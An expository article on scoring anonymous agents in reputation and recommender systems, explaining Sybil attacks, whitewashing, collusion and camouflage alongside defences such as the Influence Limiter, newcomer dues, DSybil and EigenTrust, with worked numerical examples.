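# Trust-weighted aggregation without persistent identities: scoring anonymous agents by their behaviour

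## What a trust score can rest on when identities do not last

Trust-weighted aggregation combines inputs from many agents, which may be people or programs, so that reliable agents count for more. Each input, called a *signal*, is a vote, rating, review, label, or proposed update to a shared machine-learning model. An agent's *trust score* is a number, computed from its observed behaviour, that estimates how far others can rely on its signals. The agent's *weight*, usually a function of the score, sets how much its signal influences the aggregate.

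Much of the research on trust scores comes from online marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks, where the systems that produce them are usually called "reputation systems". *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) measures the success of such a system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future interactions. Making these predictions requires recognising the same agent from one interaction to the next. Trust and reputation models therefore assume long-lived identities, as *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) points out, and in practice this assumption often fails. A *persistent identity* links an agent's actions over time and is hard to replace or duplicate. Visitors who vote without logging in don't have one, and neither do sellers who can open a new account in a minute. Even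 where accounts last, *churn*, the rate at which agents leave and new ones arrive, limits how much history a score can use.

### The weighted average

If agent i sends the value xᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, the simplest trust-weighted aggregate is

Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

that is, each value times its weight, added up and divided by the total weight. Equal weights give the ordinary mean. For a vote between two options, let x be 1 for one option and 0 for the other, and the formula gives the weighted share of the vote. Doubling every weight changes nothing, because only the ratios between weights matter.

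An operator who suspects an agent can remove its signal by setting its weight to zero, or can just reduce the weight. Suppose eight honest raters give a product 3 stars and two manipulators give it 5. The plain mean is 3.4. Halving the manipulators' weight brings it to about 3.2, and removing them brings it to 3. Removal does more good than reduction when the suspicion is right, but more harm when it is wrong. Honest agents do end up with low scores. Hoffman and colleagues mention peers in a network who look unreliable only because their connection failed for a while. Some systems convert a continuous score into "trusted" or "not trusted" because users find a yes-or-no label easier to act on, but this discards the difference between a strong suspicion and a faint one.

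### What an operator can observe

How much behaviour the operator can score depends on which actions it can link. Two actions are *unlinkable* when an observer cannot tell well enough whether they came from the same agent.

The operator can see an unlinked signal's content, its time of arrival and its distance from other signals about the same item, but cannot connect it to the sender's earlier or later signals. If the item has a known answer, the operator can check the signal directly, but cannot use the result to weight any other signal.

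A linked session connects several signals from one visit, for example through a browser cookie. This shows the signals' order, pace and consistency, and allows statistical tests on the session. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, gives an example based on pace. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so a 7,000-word paper takes roughly half an hour. An assessment that arrives five minutes after the assessor first opened the paper therefore cannot come from a full reading. Prost treats this as a hint, not proof, since honest reviewers skim.

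A disposable account can build up a record of ratings, payments, and right and wrong forecasts over weeks or years, but its holder decides when that record ends. Holders have reason to keep accounts with good records and abandon those with bad ones, so the records of the accounts still active at any moment overstate how well their holders have behaved.

### The evidence available

From these observations a score can draw on five kinds of evidence:

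- An agent whose signals usually land near those of other agents earns a higher score for agreement.
- Unusual similarity between agents, such as a hundred accounts sending the same ratings in the same order, suggests a single source and lowers the weight of each.
- The operator can compare an agent with an *anchor*, a small set of agents, answers or data trusted from outside the system.
- Links such as ratings, endorsements or payments between agents allow trust to pass from one agent to another.
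- Past predictive success counts in favour of an agent whose earlier signals moved the aggregate towards what later turned out to be right.

Agreement takes the least computation of these, but it has a well-known defect. Methods that look for unfair ratings by comparing ratings with one another usually assume that the unfair ones are a minority. According to Such, the methods become less effective and can even do harm when that assumption fails. Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015) raise a more basic objection in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, arguing that discounting a claim because it departs from prior expectation introduces confirmation bias. An honest agent who has noticed something new loses weight just when the new information would be useful. Similarity is hard to interpret because honest agents who look at the same item also tend to agree. It can be evidence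 of accuracy or of coordination, and the operator has to judge which.

Scoring agents by predictive success avoids this circle because each agent is judged against a later outcome. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) does this with an algorithm called the Influence Limiter. Suppose a recommender predicts that a user will give a film 3.0 stars, and a rating from another person, Jo, shifts the prediction to 3.6. If the user later gives the film 4, Jo's rating has cut the error from 1.0 to 0.4 and Jo earns credit. If the user gives it 2, the error has grown and Jo loses credit. On each new item, the algorithm scales down Jo's influence so that the most harm Jo could do never exceeds Jo's credit plus a small allowance c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the system should withstand and c is the total damage its operator will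 tolerate. This means that n attackers who each use their whole allowance do at most c damage in total. The method needs a later outcome to score against and an identity that lasts until the outcome arrives, and an unlinked signal offers no such identity.

### Sybil attacks, whitewashing, collusion and camouflage

A *Sybil attack* is one actor gaining influence by operating many identities. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed it for networks in which strangers' computers meet with no central authority to certify who is who. One computer can convince another that two identities are distinct only by having them do something that a single machine could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved four limits on this approach:

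- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities.
- If the checks do not happen simultaneously, the attacker can present any number, since the same machine passes one check and then moves on to the next.
- If newcomers can enter on the word of q accepted identities, q dishonest participants can admit an unlimited number of fakes.
- If honest participants accept identities at different times, even a minimal attacker can collect vouchers group by group. With 1,000 honest participants and a requirement of 10 vouchers, that yields 100 identities.

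If each hostile participant can pose as ten identities, a system that can tolerate a third of its identities being hostile can tolerate only a thirtieth of its participants being hostile. Preventing participants from holding multiple identities would require that everyone have nearly equal resources, that the system check all identities at the same time, and that each identity need more vouchers than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large networks.

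These proofs concern counting identities. A trust score instead lets identities multiply and is meant to keep their combined influence small. But Prost cites a theorem of Cheng and Friedman that every symmetric reputation function, meaning one that gives the same result however the agents are renamed, is vulnerable to Sybil attacks. Some functions that compute trust outwards from chosen agents are Sybil-proof, which is the formal case for anchors. The scope of the impossibility results depends on what counts as a successful attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat and colleagues, 2021) shows that an earlier impossibility result, by Seuken and Parkes, no longer holds under stricter definitions of the attacker's benefit.

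*Whitewashing* is dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. For example, a seller might take payment, deliver nothing, and open a new account after complaints accumulate. Scores based only on complaints encourage this because a newcomer scores as well as someone with years of honest dealing. A starting score that seems neutral can encourage it too. In a standard scheme that Prost describes, an agent with r good and s bad outcomes has belief r/(r+s+2) and uncertainty 2/(r+s+2). If the weight is belief plus half the uncertainty, an account with one good outcome and three bad ones has a weight of 1/3, while an empty account has 1/2, so the cheat gains by starting again. If the weight is belief alone, the old account has 1/6 and the empty one has zero, so whitewashing no longer helps. Prost's general rule is that a new identity must be worth less than a damaged one.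 This rule also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

*Collusion* is several identities coordinating their signals, whether or not one actor controls them. Such's classification separates ballot stuffing, in which the group praises one of its own, from bad-mouthing, in which it attacks a rival. A guarantee of one account per person would stop Sybil attacks but not collusion. Requiring proof of a real transaction offers limited protection, since colluders can trade with one another and collect genuine receipts. Hoffman and colleagues also describe teams that take turns, with one member cheating while another behaves well and rebuilds its scores. Two members of a team may never interact, which makes the team hard to detect from links between identities.

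*Camouflage* is behaving like an honest agent most of the time in order to keep a good score. A seller may deliver faithfully on many small sales and then cheat on a large one. If the score weights every sale equally and never lets old ones fade, the seller can build a good record easily and will lose it slowly. The Influence Limiter makes camouflage harder because an attacker has to do measurable good before doing comparable harm. However, its guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating, and Resnick and Sami leave open whether a rating could mislead the system about later items. Camouflage is also easier for an attacker who knows what the score measures. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many systems depend on secret algorithms, low stakes or side information about malicious users for protection. Prost instead assumes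 that the attacker knows the rules, which is safer for a published method.

### How many identities an attacker needs

Let honest agents hold a total weight W, and let every new identity start with weight w₀. An attacker with k new identities holds k·w₀ out of a total of W + k·w₀. That share reaches one half when

k = W / w₀

If 1,000 established honest agents each have weight 1 and newcomers have weight 0.1, an attacker needs 10,000 new identities to hold half the total weight, instead of the 1,000 needed if newcomers had full weight. Shifting an average takes far fewer. About 1,111 identities give the attacker a tenth of the weight, and if they all give 5 stars to a product that honest raters put at 3, the average rises to 3.2.

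Under the formula, lowering w₀ can make an attack as hard as the operator wants, but only if the honest agents' total weight W does not fall with it. If the honest agents are also newcomers, N of them hold W = N·w₀, and the attacker needs N·w₀/w₀ = N identities, however low w₀ is.

Most systems have a mix of established and new agents. If a fraction v of the N honest agents are established, with weight 1, and the rest are new, with weight w₀, the attacker needs N(v/w₀ + 1 − v) new identities to match their total weight. For 1,000 honest agents and a starting weight of 0.1, that is 10,000 identities when all are established, 5,500 when half are, and 1,900 when a tenth are. High churn therefore removes most of the protection even if the rule stays the same. The operator can cut w₀ again, to 0.01, which raises the last figure to 10,900. But then the 100 established agents hold about 92% of the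 honest weight, and the other 900 have almost no influence.

The cost of an attack depends on the price of each identity as well as the number needed. If an identity costs p and starts with weight w₀, an attacker must spend p·W/w₀ to match the other agents' total weight W and so hold half the weight. A lower w₀ raises that cost, but if p is zero the attack is free at any w₀. Prost makes the same point about rate limits, since an attacker with free identities can increase their total allowance by opening more accounts.

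Resnick and Sami prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. To hold total damage below c against n fake identities, a recommender must in the worst case discard an amount of information from each genuine rater that grows with log(n/c). This is because an informed rater and a random guesser look alike until they have submitted many ratings, so limiting the guesser's influence also limits the informed rater's. The logarithm grows slowly, so the loss may be tolerable for moderate n, but with no bound on n, a robust recommender must discard everything genuine raters contribute.

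In voting theory, *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer) studies rules that treat all options alike and never reward a voter for casting extra votes or staying away. Between two options, such a rule can follow the votes only if they are unanimous. Otherwise it must flip a fair coin, even if the tally is 999 to 1. The theorem assumes that extra votes cost nothing, and *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies what becomes possible when each one has a cost.

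### How often a flag is right

Even when identities are hard to obtain, the operator must still decide whom to distrust, and that decision depends heavily on how rare manipulators are. Suppose 2% of 10,000 sessions come from manipulators (the *base rate*), and a test flags 90% of the manipulators' sessions (its *detection rate*) and 5% of the honest ones (its *false-positive rate*). It flags 180 of the 200 manipulator sessions and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones, so about 27% of its 670 flags are correct. At a base rate of 20%, about 82% would be correct.

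Suppose the sessions vote between options A and B. Honest voters prefer A by 4,940 to 4,860, and all 200 manipulators vote for B. If false positives occur at the same rate among honest voters in both camps, they affect 247 of A's voters and 243 of B's honest voters.

| Treatment of flagged sessions | Weight for A | Weight for B | Manipulators' share of weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 4,940 | 5,060 | 2.0% | B by 120 |
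| Half weight | 4,816.5 | 4,848.5 | 1.1% | B by 32 |
| Removal | 4,693 | 4,637 | 0.2% | A by 56 |

Removing the flagged sessions restores the honest majority, even though nearly three-quarters of them were honest. Halving their weight does not. The wrong flags barely affect the result here because they are spread evenly enough to cancel out. Real errors seldom are. A test based on agreement will tend to flag honest people with unusual views, and those people may well vote alike. If more than 275 of the 490 false positives fall on A's voters, B wins under removal. If all of them do, B wins by 430 under removal and by 275 under half weight, so half weight limits the damage from a biased test.

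A second, independent test of the same quality would make flags much more accurate. Flagging only the sessions that fail both tests would catch 162 manipulators and about 25 honest sessions, so 87% of flags would be right. A long session might contain enough behaviour for two tests, but a single vote seldom does. Independence is harder to achieve, because a careless but honest rater who fails one test will probably fail the next for the same reason. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) list lack of effort in giving feedback, alongside dishonesty, as a threat to reputation systems.

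## How much a newcomer's signal should count

A low starting weight removes the benefit of whitewashing, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used game theory to prove that when names are free and people sometimes make mistakes, no convention does noticeably better than distrusting every newcomer.

One of their examples is an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. When members found out, many parents stopped posting, and the group agreed to let a coordinator check that members were parents. The suspicion put off some innocent newcomers.

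### Paying dues

In the model, a random draw pairs up the players in every round. The two partners choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and a player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves permanently and new players replace them, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but a player may take a new name at no cost before any round, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

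If names were permanent, players could easily sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. A cheat would gain 1 point but lose 2 in one round of punishment. When players can change names freely, this rule fails because a cheat can take the extra point and return as a newcomer, with whom everyone cooperates.

A much harsher rule, under which everybody defects for ever after a single defection by anyone, could sustain cooperation if nobody made mistakes, but one mistaken defection would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick include such mistakes in their model. With a small probability ε a player does the opposite of what they intended, and with the same probability a player accidentally loses their name and has to start again. A few malicious players who enjoy causing trouble would have a similar effect. Shortening the collective punishment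 to a few rounds doesn't solve the problem in a large population, where somebody makes a mistake almost every round.

A convention that puts newcomers at a disadvantage survives even when agents can take new names. Veterans in good standing cooperate with one another, as do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes defects. Everyone defects against an agent that breaks the convention, so its best option is to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

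The dues have to be just large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. In a large population where slips are rare, that means a veteran defects against a newcomer with probability

1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

If α is 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average and the probability is about 0.585. A veteran who cheats for 1 extra point and then changes names is still in the game next round with probability 0.9. The next partner is a veteran nine times out of ten, and the renamed player loses 2 points if that veteran defects. One time in ten the partner is another newcomer, and the renamed player loses the chance to take the 1 extra point that a veteran could have taken. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.585 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), which comes to 1, the same as the gain from cheating.

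An honest player pays these dues too. Over a lifetime they cost 1/(2 − α) points on average, here about 0.53 out of a possible 10, so the average payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α) ≈ 0.947

The number of points a player loses over its lifetime hardly depends on churn, staying between 0.5 and 0.6 for any α up to 0.3. Higher churn means players stay for fewer rounds, so the loss is a larger share of what they could have earned. Players who stay for 100 rounds lose 0.5% of what full cooperation would bring, and players who stay for four lose 14%.

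### Why no convention does better

The theorem concerns the game's equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. For any α below 0.3 and any target above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches the target once ε is small enough and the population is large enough that players can expect a certain number of slips per round.

The proof rests on two observations. First, veterans must on average do better than newcomers, by enough to make cheating and returning under a new name pointless. Second, transferring points from newcomers to veterans creates that gap with the least waste. When a veteran defects against a cooperating newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 points and the veteran gains 1, so each defection destroys only 1 point. Trial periods in which newcomers play for low stakes waste more, because nobody gains what the newcomers lose.

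Imposing dues on newcomers only after a round in which some veteran misbehaved would rarely spare them in a large group. With 1,000 players who each slip 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 passes without a slip. Dues that rise gradually with the number of recent defections also fail, because one player's decision to cheat barely changes the total when there are many players.

The model generously assumes that players see a complete and accurate record of what every name has done, which few real systems can offer. Other assumptions limit the result. It applies to large populations, and in a small group where slips are very rare, collective punishment can still work. The model also assumes that players leave for reasons unrelated to the game, so nobody cheats because they are about to quit.

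Dues take many forms. Sellers on eBay may hold back goods until a new buyer's cheque clears, and traders of *Magic* cards expect the person without a reputation to send their card first. In a scoring system, the dues are a low starting weight. Prost's example is Sporas, which starts newcomers at the minimum reputation.

### Entry fees and one identifier per person

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to trust newcomers immediately. One is to charge for each name. If the fees go back to the players in equal shares, someone who stays for an average time recovers the money and society loses nothing. However, people who expect to leave early would lose money, and the payments would tempt others to stay after losing interest.

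If the operator keeps the entry fee, a fee high enough to deter rich players can shut out poor ones. Suppose that a unit of money is worth 1 point to poor players and 0.01 points to rich ones, with α again at 0.1. The fee must be about 111 units to stop rich players from cheating and re-registering. Poor players would then stay out, because they can expect at most 10 points from a lifetime in the game. A fee of 10 units, the most a poor player would pay, is worth only 0.1 points to a rich player, who can gain 1 point by cheating. A refundable bond that players forfeit for misconduct needs an authority that everyone trusts to judge their behaviour.

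The other remedy is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary issues each person at most one identifier for a given "arena", say a family of support groups, without learning which identifier belongs to whom. This is possible with blind signatures, a cryptographic technique that Friedman and Resnick explain using an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant types a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet inside. The applicant takes out the sheet and can use it to prove that the pseudonym is their only one for that arena.

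Players can still use ordinary names, but others defect against anyone who does. Honest players therefore choose the committed identifier. It is then enough, once again, to punish only those who cheated in the last round, and newcomers are no longer put at a disadvantage. Modern anonymous credentials build on the same idea that a system can check that someone is unique without learning who they are.

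The intermediary could still use timing to match each new pseudonym to the latest applicant, unless applicants wait before using theirs. A person could also collect several pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities, although Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. A wider arena gives each pseudonym a longer record, but it also links activities that people may want to keep apart, such as selling sex toys and selling children's toys.

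### Influence earned by improving predictions

Permanent names would not settle how much a newcomer's *rating* should count. In the game, everyone can see who defected, and reputation serves only to motivate good behaviour. But people can't directly see whether a rating is accurate, and an honest rater with a permanent name may still be a poor judge.

The Influence Limiter (Resnick and Sami, 2007) gives newcomers a little influence immediately and requires them to earn more. It is modelled on prediction markets, where traders gain or lose according to how much they improve on the current price. Each rater's allowance and credit form a budget R, which starts at c/n, where c is the tolerated damage and n is the number of fake identities the system must withstand. The budget applies to one target user, or to a group who all receive the same recommendations.

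In a simple version of the rule, let p be the predicted chance that the target user will like an item, and let q be what that prediction would become if the new rating had full influence. Let y be 1 if the user later likes the item and 0 if not. The error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

1. The rater's influence is β = min(1, R).
2. The prediction moves from p to p + β(q − p).
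3. When the user reveals y, the budget becomes R + β[(y − p)² − (y − q)²].

The bracket in step 3 is the error before the rating minus the error the rating would have left at full influence. It cannot fall below −1, so a rater loses at most β. Since β is never more than R, the budget never drops below zero. Because squared error is convex, moving only part of the way from p to q removes at least as much error as the rater is credited with removing. Over any number of items, the harm a rater does therefore exceeds the good by at most the starting budget c/n, which limits the net harm from n identities to c.

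Fake identities cannot get round this by colluding. If one spoils a prediction so that another can earn credit by repairing it, the second never earns more than the first loses. The guarantee holds whatever the proportion of honest raters. A rater gains the most influence by rating honestly.

Here is one rater's budget over six items, with c = 1 and n = 10, so the budget starts at 0.1. Each time the rater arrives, the prediction is 0.5, and the rating would push it to 1.

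| Item | Budget before | Prediction after the rating | User's verdict | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.550 | liked | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.563 | liked | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.578 | liked | 0.195 |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.598 | disliked | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 0.524 | liked | 0.061 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.531 | liked | 0.076 |

A correct rating multiplies the budget by 1.25 and a wrong one divides it by 4, so one mistake cancels the gains from more than six correct ratings. The penalty is this steep because the ratings in the example are given with complete certainty.

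### What honest raters lose

Because the budget grows by multiplication, the number of ratings needed for full influence grows with the logarithm of n. If c stays at 1, a rater who is never wrong needs 21 ratings like those above to reach full influence when n is 100, and 42 when n is 10,000. In the first case, the 21 ratings could have removed 5.25 points of error, but the limiter lets them remove only about 1.6.

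Raters who make mistakes wait longer. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time and the recommender accounts for this by moving its predictions only to 0.8 or 0.2. A correct rating then multiplies the budget by 1.21 and a wrong one by 0.61. The budget grows by about 5.5% per rating on average, so it takes roughly 86 ratings to get from 0.01 to full influence. All 86 must be for items that the target user also rates. Many honest people will never leave that many, so under the limiter their ratings will count for almost nothing.

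Resnick and Sami proved that the limiter's total loss from an honest rater grows no faster than log(n/c), which is within a constant factor of the unavoidable worst-case loss they established in 2008. The logarithm arises because some fake identities guess correctly by luck. If 1,024 fake identities rate items by tossing a coin, about 32 still have perfect records after five items, and about one does after ten. A system that grants full influence after five correct ratings would therefore grant it to about 32 guessers. To be safe, it must wait for about log₂ n ratings, which delays honest experts too. A better algorithm could shorten the wait by a constant factor, but the wait would still grow with n.

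### Building trust and then spending it

Attackers who use camouflage, earning a good record before they cheat, are harder to stop than random guessers. Prost mentions TrustGuard, a peer-to-peer system designed partly to counter "strategic oscillation", in which an agent alternates between good and bad behaviour. A common response is to make trust slow to gain and quick to lose. Prost points out that this fails on its own when agents can create new identities at will, because an attacker can abandon the ruined account and avoid any further loss. A trial period doesn't help much either, because an attacker who needs ten correct votes to gain trust can cast them and then cheat.

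The Influence Limiter handles this attack by making the attacker earn influence with accurate ratings before it can do much harm. An account that starts with a budget of 0.01 and gives 21 correct ratings of the kind in the table ends up with a budget of 1.08, and its ratings remove 1.6 points of error. If it then starts to lie, its first false rating moves a prediction from 0.5 to the wrong extreme, which adds 0.75 to the total error and cuts the budget to 0.33. The next false rating adds about 0.2, and the one after that about 0.04. However long the attacker goes on, it adds only about 1.0 in total, less than the 1.6 it removed. Opening a fresh account would give it only 0.01 of new budget.

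This protection works only if the outcome becomes known. No later event can prove a voter right in a poll on a matter of taste. An operator could use the eventual majority as a substitute, but that brings back scoring by agreement, which needs an honest majority. Even where outcomes exist, some may never be recorded. If false ratings persuade the target user to skip a good film, the user never rates it and the attackers lose nothing. Resnick and Sami list correcting for this selection bias among the open problems.

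The guarantee also treats all items alike. Resnick and Sami deliberately limit net damage instead of damage on any single item, because this lets them give proven raters more influence and discard less information. But a fraudster could, with little effort, rate 21 films honestly to gain enough influence for one believable recommendation of a worthless investment. The guarantee would still hold, because it counts the investment as one item, like each film. An operator could count errors on the investment 50 times and limit a rater's influence there to R/50. A rater with a budget of 1 would then have at most 2% influence, but the same limit would apply to honest experts on the item where users most need them.

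Credit can also be too easy to earn. *DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, criticises methods that reward the first voters on an item most. Attackers who can tell that a news story will be popular can vote for it before anyone else. Their votes are correct but add nothing, because enough honest votes would have arrived anyway. The paper also objects that the Influence Limiter's analysis assumes every user votes on every item in a fixed order, which real users don't do.

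### DSybil

DSybil, a recommendation system from 2009, gives newcomers no trust. It handles items that are either good or bad, such as stories on Digg, a news site where readers voted for what they liked. Each user has a separate trust value for every other identity. All values start at zero, and votes can only be positive.

- If the people who voted for an item together hold more than a threshold amount of Alice's trust, DSybil recommends that item. If there is no such item, it recommends one at random.
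- When a random recommendation turns out to be good, voters for it who had no trust share a fixed amount of "seed" trust, and then the trust of all its voters doubles.
- When any recommendation turns out to be bad, its voters lose half their trust.
- When an item recommended on the strength of its voters' trust turns out to be good, no trust values change.

The last rule removes the reward for voting on obvious winners, since Alice was already getting enough help. It also makes it harder for honest voters to gain trust, and attackers can exploit this by casting trusted votes for good items so that honest voters never gain trust from voting for those items. Yu and colleagues accept this because, if every good item earned trust, the number of bad recommendations could grow in proportion to the number of fake voters instead of its logarithm.

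The logarithm arises because the seed trust is split among a story's voters. Suppose 10 billion fake identities vote for the same good story as one honest reader who shares Alice's taste. Each voter receives a ten-billionth of the seed trust. The honest reader's trust must then double about 34 more times before their vote alone can trigger a recommendation. If the story has only 1,239 voters, the average number of honest votes per story on Digg, 11 more doublings are enough. This is also why the system withstands an attack much better after a quiet period, when honest readers have already received a useful amount of seed trust.

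The expected number of bad recommendations that Alice accepts is at most a constant times

D × log₂(4(H + M))

Here M is the largest number of fake identities that vote on any one item, H is the largest number of honest users who vote on any one item, and D is the smallest number of like-minded honest users whose votes cover a set share of the good items, say 60%. The constant depends on that share and on how many items are good. With H at 30,000, raising M from 1,000 to 10 billion only about doubles the bound. Yu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can make the loss grow more slowly than D log M.

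DSybil allows any number of fake identities over time, provided that M, the maximum number that can vote on the same item, stays finite. Because of this limit, DSybil doesn't conflict with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result. If votes on an item exceed some very high number, every identity must solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week to keep its vote. The DSybil paper estimates that casting 10 billion votes on one story would then take about a million hijacked computers.

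DSybil depends on D being small, as it was on Digg. In a year of data, with 496,622 users and 36,103 stories, fewer than five like-minded readers covered 60% of the stories, even if only one user in a hundred shared Alice's taste. If all users had voted equally often, it would have taken about 240 readers. DSybil works by finding the few very frequent voters who agree with Alice, so a newcomer who votes only casually contributes almost nothing, even with excellent judgement.

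From these data, Yu and colleagues calculated that with 10 billion fake voters per story, at most about 12% of the stories recommended to Alice would be bad. If she had used the system for a day before the attack began, the limit fell to 6%, and after a month to 4%. These are mathematical upper limits for any attack, so a real one might do less harm. But they depend on an artificial mix of stories. The Digg data contained no negative votes, so the researchers treated all the real stories as good and added an equal number of invented bad ones. Like the Influence Limiter, DSybil counts every bad recommendation equally, so it gives no extra protection against the one that matters most.

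Churn affects the bound on Alice's losses through D. If honest users cast ten times as many votes before they leave, D and the bound both fall to about a tenth of their previous values. If there are ten times as many honest users with the same habits, the bound falls by only about 10% when M is 10 billion. Keeping honest users longer therefore helps such a system much more than attracting more users who soon leave.

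Both methods also need the same rater to advise the same user repeatedly. Christiano studied communities where this seldom happens because only a handful of people know anything about each decision. His protocol still protects honest users, but with larger losses. If each user takes part in about k interactions, each dishonest user adds a loss that grows at most as k^(2/3). No protocol can reduce this below the order of √k, the loss incurred while gathering enough evidence to identify that user. The total loss rises in proportion to the number of dishonest users, and the protocol assumes identities that others can verify. If identities were free, an attacker could raise the total without limit by creating more of them.

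## File-sharing peers that rate one another

In a large file-sharing network, two users may exchange one file and never meet again, so few of them learn much about each other directly. EigenTrust, a scoring system from 2003, lets them learn from everyone else's downloads by combining the histories of all the *peers*, the computers that upload and download files, into one trust score for each. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed it for networks like Gnutella, where malicious peers answered almost any search with fake or damaged files. They scored peers instead of files because an attacker can produce unlimited bad files.

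### How EigenTrust computes a score

EigenTrust assumes that peers who supply good files also give honest ratings. It therefore lets trust pass along a chain, so if A trusts B and B trusts C, A has some reason to trust C.

1. Each peer i subtracts its bad downloads from peer j from its good ones. The result is the local score sᵢⱼ.
2. Peer i replaces negative scores with zero and divides the rest by their total, which gives the trust share cᵢⱼ. Each peer's shares add up to 1, so exaggerating its ratings gains it no extra influence.
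3. The system places all the initial trust on a few *pre-trusted peers*, such as the network's designers and first users. They are the anchor.
4. In every round, each peer passes its trust on in proportion to its shares, except for a fraction a, which goes back to the pre-trusted peers. The new score of peer j is tⱼ = (1 − a) Σ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a·pⱼ, where pⱼ is j's share of the anchor and is zero for ordinary peers.
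5. The rounds continue until the scores settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

Step 4 amounts to repeatedly multiplying the scores by the matrix of trust shares, and the final scores form an eigenvector of the resulting matrix, hence the name. The scores also describe a random walk, in which a walker moves from peer to peer according to the trust shares but, with probability a, jumps back to a pre-trusted peer instead. A peer's score is the fraction of time the walker spends there.

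In an example with four peers, A is pre-trusted, B is honest, and C and D are malicious partners that falsely report good downloads from each other.

| Downloader | Reported downloads | Local scores | Trust shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From B, 9 good and 1 bad; from C, 2 bad | B 8, C −2 | B 1 |
| B | From A, 10 good and 1 bad; from C, 2 good and 1 bad | A 9, C 1 | A 0.9, C 0.1 |
| C | From D, 5 good (invented) | D 5 | D 1 |
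| D | From C, 5 good (invented) | C 5 | C 1 |

With a at 0.2, the scores develop as follows:

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.160 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.621 | 0.013 | 0.051 |
| Final | 0.472 | 0.377 | 0.084 | 0.067 |

In round 2, B holds 0.8 and passes on four-fifths of it, 0.576 to A and 0.064 to C. The remaining fifth goes back to A as the anchor's share.

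If no trust went back to the anchor, C and D would end up with all the trust, because B would pass a tenth of whatever it received to C and none would ever come back. Returning a fifth of all trust to A in every round holds the pair to 15%. Returning half would hold them to 3%, but A's score would rise to 65% and B's would fall.

The local scores discard some useful information. A has received two bad files from C and has never dealt with D, but gives both a share of zero. A peer that has supplied 60 good files and 40 bad ones gets the same local score as one that has supplied 20 good files and no bad ones.

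When several peers offer a file, the downloader picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. Always picking the highest scorer would send nearly all the traffic to a single peer. Newcomers start at zero, so they would never be picked and could never raise their scores. To give them a chance, the downloader picks a peer with a score of zero 10% of the time.

### The original simulations

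Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and added malicious peers to make up as much as 70% of the network. Good peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. The malicious peers connected to the best-connected peers to receive many search requests.

When 40% of the peers were malicious and downloaders chose their sources at random, about 87% of downloads were bad. EigenTrust cut this to about 10%, roughly half of which came from honest mistakes. The result barely changed when the malicious peers formed a ring and praised one another instead of acting alone. Unlike methods that score by agreement, EigenTrust worked without an honest majority, because its trust starts from the anchor.

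But this assumes that the network computes the scores correctly. EigenTrust has no central server, so several other peers compute each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a ring with more than 40% of the peers could influence the results.

Malicious peers did more damage when they camouflaged themselves by supplying some good files. In a network with 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, the attackers did best by supplying good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. They were more efficient when they divided the work between "spies", who supplied only good files, and partners, who supplied only bad ones and received all of the spies' trust. By uploading 500 good files, attackers using spies could cause about 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 under camouflage. Part of that difference may come from the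 number of attackers, since the spy experiment had 40 and the camouflage experiment 20. But spies are hard to catch under any scoring rule that treats good uploads as a sign of honest ratings.

Kamvar and colleagues also describe two attacks that they did not simulate. In one, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred uploads and behaves well otherwise. EigenTrust doesn't protect against this because, like the Influence Limiter, it doesn't distinguish a disastrous signal from a merely bad one.

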